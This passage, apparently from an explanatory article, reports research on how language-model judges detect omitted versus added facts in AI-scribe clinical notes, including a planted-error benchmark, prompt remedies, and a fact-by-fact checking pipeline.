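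Those judgments came from models, which may have been too strict. But clinicians reached a similar conclusion about one of the two collections, ACI-Bench, in a study from Suki AI, which sells an AI scribe. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians check 40 ACI-Bench notes sentence by sentence and fact by fact. After a review of every disagreement with an automatic judge, they concluded that all 40 notes wrongly left out at least one fact and that 32 contained a hallucinated sentence. One note described a tender left wrist when the patient had come about pain in the right arm. The notes wrongly omitted 368 (18%) of the 2,062 facts that came up in the consultations.

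### Building a note with a known gap

Fox and colleagues therefore took their answer key from the transcripts, and built each test pair in four steps:

1. A language model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Three further model calls checked the list.
2. Models repaired the clinician's note until it agreed with the list. This became the clean note.
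3. Models made a copy with a single error by removing, adding or altering one fact.
4. Models from different developers checked the edit, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves, for which people had already listed the facts. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

Removing a fact completely was difficult, partly because 32% of the facts in the clean clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the checks, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also made partial omissions on purpose. Some left a fragment of the deleted statement, while others removed the main statement but left a full restatement elsewhere. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear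 in the doctor's conclusions.

The finished set has 500 pairs, and the main results use 495 of them: 293 omissions and 202 commissions. Of the omissions, 150 are complete removals, 86 leave a fragment and 57 leave a restatement. Two models graded the severity of each omission as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the lower grade counted when they disagreed. Without written guidance, two models had barely agreed on severity, with a kappa of 0.18. A written rubric raised it to 0.66. An outside clinician who used the same rubric on other findings gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade off in the other three.

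### Scoring a note against its twin

The first measure, paired discrimination, shows whether a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin. It is

(*L* + *T*/2) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of pairs, *L* the number in which the flawed note scores lower, and *T* the number of ties. The best of the judges scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%. In the other 16% it preferred the note with the omission. That gives 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5.

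As with the contrastive challenge sets for translation, a good ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold. A judge in a hospital needs one, because it receives a single note and no twin. Suppose a judge gives these scores out of 10:

| Consultation | Clean note | Note with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 |

Its paired discrimination is perfect. But flagging every score below 8.5 catches both omissions and also flags B's clean note, while flagging only scores below 6.5 misses the omission in A. The researchers therefore also measured the share of flawed and clean notes each judge flagged on its own, and called a detector usable only if it flagged at most 10% of clean notes.

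### Eight judges, two kinds of error

The eight main judges used the same GPT-family model but differed in three ways. The instructions asked either about faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supported the note) or also about completeness (whether the note left out anything important). The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers either asked once or combined eight answers.

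| Instructions | Answer | Times asked | Commissions (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
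| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge was far better at detecting commissions (added or altered content) than omissions, with paired scores of 0.79 to 0.94 against 0.50 to 0.63. The gap was wider when judges saw single notes. The simplest judge, in the first row, flagged 84% of the notes with a commission but only 10% of those with an omission, hardly more than the 9% of clean notes it flagged.

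Four of these judges were not told to look for missing facts, so their failure on omissions is unsurprising. The other four are a fairer test, and they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. The two that flagged the most omissions also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes. The asymmetry could also come partly from how the researchers made the errors, because they made all the commissions in an earlier round than most of the omissions. When they left out the older omissions, however, the best judge's gap widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. The best judge also did well on errors that physicians had labelled for another project, with a paired score of 0.83, but those were all commissions, and the omissions have no comparable outside check.

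A Gemini model given two of the same sets of instructions performed better overall but was also worse at detecting omissions than commissions. Asked once for a score covering both faithfulness and completeness, it reached 0.96 on commissions and 0.68 on omissions. It flagged 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the clean ones, so a plain judge can detect some omissions if the model is good enough. Part of the improvement may come from reasoning, which was switched off for the GPT model but could not be switched off for the Gemini model.

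### Severity had the opposite effect

The best of the eight judges detected critical omissions more easily than less important ones, the opposite of what we would expect if judges missed the worst errors most. Its paired score was 0.683 for critical omissions, 0.586 for supporting ones and 0.568 for peripheral ones. The Gemini judge's scores followed the same order, at 0.754, 0.614 and 0.590.

How much of the fact survived had a larger effect. The best judge scored 0.690 when the fact was completely removed, 0.607 when a fragment remained, and 0.526, little better than guessing, when a restatement remained. This effect does not explain why the judge did better on critical omissions than on peripheral ones, because complete removals, which it detected best, made up only 56% of the critical omissions and 74% of the peripheral ones.

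These figures measure how the judge ranked each incomplete note against its complete twin. Even at 0.683, the judge often scored a note missing a critical fact as high as the complete one, or higher. It did better when the missing fact was more serious, but not well enough to be reliable.

### A gap leaves nothing to examine

Fox and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the fact that an omission leaves nothing in the text for a judge to mark, as in the translation campaigns. A judge can check an invented dose against the transcript, but it can catch a missing allergy only if it looks for one.

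They build on an earlier experiment outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A simple program can solve this task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71%, but only 31% on code.

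When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines, three of the models found nearly all the insertions in poems, with an F1 of about 99.5%. Deletions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, so a single missing fact in a long note may be especially hard to find.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism makes deletions hard for language models to detect. Attention finds relevant text by comparing a query vector with a vector, called a key, for each piece of text. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no keys to compare. To test this explanation, they put the words "missing line" in place of each deletion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

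This fits the explanation but does not prove it. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where the gaps are and how many exist, which would help any reader. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Nobody can use the same fix on a clinical note, because placing the markers would require knowing what was missing.

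Notes also pose a difficulty that the poems did not, because a good clinical note leaves out most of the conversation. The judge has to find what is missing and decide whether it belonged in the note. A translation, by contrast, should carry over nearly everything in its source, and some detectors of omissions in translation work largely because a truncated output is too short. Using their automatic judge, Gupta and colleagues found that in Suki's own data, even notes that clinicians gave the top rating omitted about 21% of the facts discussed. Some of the apparent failures to detect omissions may therefore reflect uncertainty about which omissions matter.

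### Remedies that did not work

The table of eight judges already includes three attempted remedies: asking about completeness, using a score, and asking eight times. Each raised the paired score for omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. Together they raised it from 0.500 to 0.634, but no combination gave a usable detector.

Rewording the judge's instructions helped only slightly more. The instructions in Composo's product included a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered the judge's paired score for omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised the score to 0.556, and the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged rose from 16% under the original wording to 26%. The judge flagged 12% of clean notes under all three wordings, so the added instruction helped somewhat with no apparent increase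 in false alarms, but the result was still too weak to use.

Fox and colleagues then used GEPA, a program that uses a language model to review a prompt's mistakes and rewrite the prompt, keeping the rewrites that score better. In the main trial, the best rewrite of a fact-checking prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new consultations. The apparent gain came from only 11 pairs, 8 of which favoured the new prompt, so it could easily have been chance.

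Independent work at Johns Hopkins University shows a similar pattern on a different task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out information a patient needed. On 540 answers labelled by clinicians, the models' area under the ROC curve was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. On a second dataset, the best model reached 0.66. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

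Adding worked examples to the instructions mostly made the judges flag more answers. On the second dataset, examples raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 from 0.54 to 0.67 under one set of instructions, but its area under the curve fell from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that examples shift the threshold without helping the judges separate complete from incomplete answers. But in their table, Llama 3.3's area under the curve rose from 0.53 to 0.63 under the same instructions.

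Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise, the clinician flagged a missing warning against weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of any mention of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The study did not test errors of commission, so it cannot confirm that omissions are harder to detect. Its judges also had no transcript to establish which facts belonged in the answer.

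### Checking fact by fact

The method that helped replaces one open question with many narrow ones. For example, one of the facts removed in the benchmark was a patient's mention of an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. A judge given the question "does this note record an allergy to clindamycin?" only has to look for it, while a judge given "is anything missing?" has to recall the allergy by itself. Checking a translation with questions about the source works the same way.

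Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in stages:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes doubtful or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest.
3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact in full, in part or not at all. A further check looks again at any fact it calls absent.
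4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters a great deal, because the conventional alternative of flagging notes that cover a low share of the facts finds fewer omissions. One missing fact among 38 lowers coverage by only 2.6 percentage points, and clean notes never reach full coverage either. Coverage averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. On a subset of 131 omissions and 47 clean notes, the rule about critical facts found 20.6% of the omissions and flagged one clean note. A coverage threshold based on the same verdicts also flagged one clean note but found only 7.6% of the omissions.

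A further experiment separated the effect of having a list of facts from the effect of checking each fact. On the same subset, a plain judge had a paired score of 0.570. Adding the pipeline's list of facts to its instructions raised the score to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about 30% of the improvement, and the separate verdicts apparently accounted for the rest. When the plain judge could reason at length, it scored 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it, both below the simpler pipeline's score.

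The pipeline may have an advantage on this benchmark that it would not have elsewhere, because it extracts facts from a transcript in much the same way as the researchers did when they built the test. However, they also tried a cruder fact-by-fact method, with different prompts and a different model for the extraction, and its paired score of 0.801 was as good as the pipeline's. A physician also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But ten notes is a small sample, and the physician co-authored the study.

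Gupta and colleagues provide better outside evidence, although they too work for a company with an interest in the result. Their judge checks each fact from the transcript and flags those the note wrongly leaves out. The three clinicians had labelled the 40 ACI-Bench notes without seeing the judge's output. Against those first labels, the judge found 79% of the omissions, and 56% of the facts it flagged were real omissions, compared with 16% if it had flagged facts at random. When the researchers deliberately deleted a detail, the judge detected the omission in 30 of 36 notes. A related judge detected an invented examination result in all 40 notes, so omissions were still missed more often than inventions, but the gap was much smaller.

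Giving a language-model judge a ready-made list of questions helps only to a limited extent. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared ten language models with a clinician on 46 fixed questions about the completeness of hospital discharge summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, at 0.50, although it gave the same answer as the clinician 80% of the time.

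### The pipeline and the single prompt

The winning prompt from an early GEPA search used the same idea, though no one had suggested it. Its instruction was to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the researchers ran every candidate without reasoning and with a short limit on the answer, so the judge had no room to follow the instruction. When they ran the unchanged prompt with extended reasoning, it became the best detector in the study. The judge scores each note from 0 to 10, and the researchers flagged a note if it scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

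| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Omissions with a surviving restatement flagged | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Paired score, commissions | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

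The single prompt finds significantly more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, or a third if the pipeline's list is reused for several notes on the same consultation. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they are based on only 3 and 7 false alarms in 112 clean notes. The pipeline's flags are more useful, however. A clinician told that the clindamycin allergy is missing can check it in seconds, while one told only that a note scored 9 has to compare the whole note with the transcript.

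Both methods found critical omissions more often than others. The pipeline did so because its rule ignores facts with a lower grade. The single prompt has no such rule, but it flagged 89 of the 151 notes with a critical omission (59%) and only 19 of the 142 with a lesser one (13%). Critical facts were somewhat more often removed completely, but that difference alone would produce detection rates of about 39% and 34%. The single prompt's results are therefore stronger evidence than the paired scores that severity makes an omission easier to detect. Even the better method, however, missed four in ten critical omissions.

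The pipeline is poor at detecting commissions because an invented fact does not reduce the share of real facts that the note covers. Anyone who uses it needs a second judge to check that the transcript supports the note's contents.

A result in the paper's appendix weakens the case for both recommended methods. When the researchers asked the plain Gemini judge once for a score and counted anything below 10 as a flag, it flagged 44.9% of the notes with omissions and 9.6% of the clean ones. That is within their limit for a usable detector, and the judge caught more omissions than either recommended method. They warn that this threshold may not work on other notes, but the single prompt depends on the same threshold. Restructuring the task clearly helped the GPT model. With a better model, an ordinary question may already do as well at flagging whole notes, though it does not name the missing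 fact.

### From constructed errors to real notes

Each flawed note in the benchmark has one planted error in otherwise complete text, but real notes rarely fit this pattern. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no fault in the other 174.

With unchanged thresholds, the pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with confirmed omissions, and the single prompt flagged 85%. But the pipeline also flagged 22% of the notes in which the panel found no fault, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of these flags may be correct, since those notes can still lack something. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note.

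Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, roughly the proportion in the collection these notes came from. At the rates measured on real notes, the single prompt would flag about 128 of the 150 and about 376 of the other 850, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, it flagged 32% of those with omissions and 5% of the others. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 48 of the 150 notes with omissions, miss the other 102, and wrongly flag about 44 notes without omissions. A hospital would need a set of its own notes that people had already checked to choose such a threshold.

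Nobody has yet shown a setting that keeps the pipeline's false alarms on real notes below 10%. Its explanations were more reliable. It flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and for 34 of them it identified the fact that the panel had found missing, although a program made that comparison by matching words.

Gupta and colleagues had the same problem with 1,446 notes from their company's scribe. Their judge found at least one omission in 97% of them, so a flag on a whole note barely distinguished one note from another. They recommend reporting the share of facts a note omits. Notes that clinicians rated lower did slightly worse on a measure combining this share with five other error rates, but the correlation was only −0.15, far too weak to choose which notes a person should read.

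### Facts that survive somewhere else

Almost every method failed on restated facts. The best of the eight judges scored 0.526, the GPT judges stayed at about 0.5 even with extended reasoning, and the pipeline's rule caught none of the 57 cases. With the Gemini model as its checker, the pipeline ranked these notes somewhat better than chance, at 0.636, but its rule still caught none.

Arguably, the judges are right to pass these notes, since a check for whether the note contains the allergy should succeed if the allergy is still there. Fox and colleagues answer that in 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a reader who went to the expected section would not see it. But in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, which another doctor is likely to read. Many of these cases are perhaps better described as misplaced facts than as missing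 ones, and pooling them with true omissions makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers suggest checking each section of the note separately, but have not tested this.

### Physicians and planted errors

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. If a gap were hard to notice simply because there is nothing to look at, the physicians should have missed omissions more often. Fox and colleagues report this study but did not test the question themselves.

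This suggests that the asymmetry comes more from language models than from reviewing in general. The comparison is loose, because messages to patients are shorter and simpler than consultation notes, and the physicians had no source document. In another study that the paper cites, clinicians who had the source found 50% of omissions. The physicians found factual errors and omissions at equal rates partly because they missed many factual errors. On single notes in the benchmark, the simplest judge flagged 84% of commissions, a much higher rate than the physicians achieved on their task, while the best methods found omissions at about the physicians' rate.
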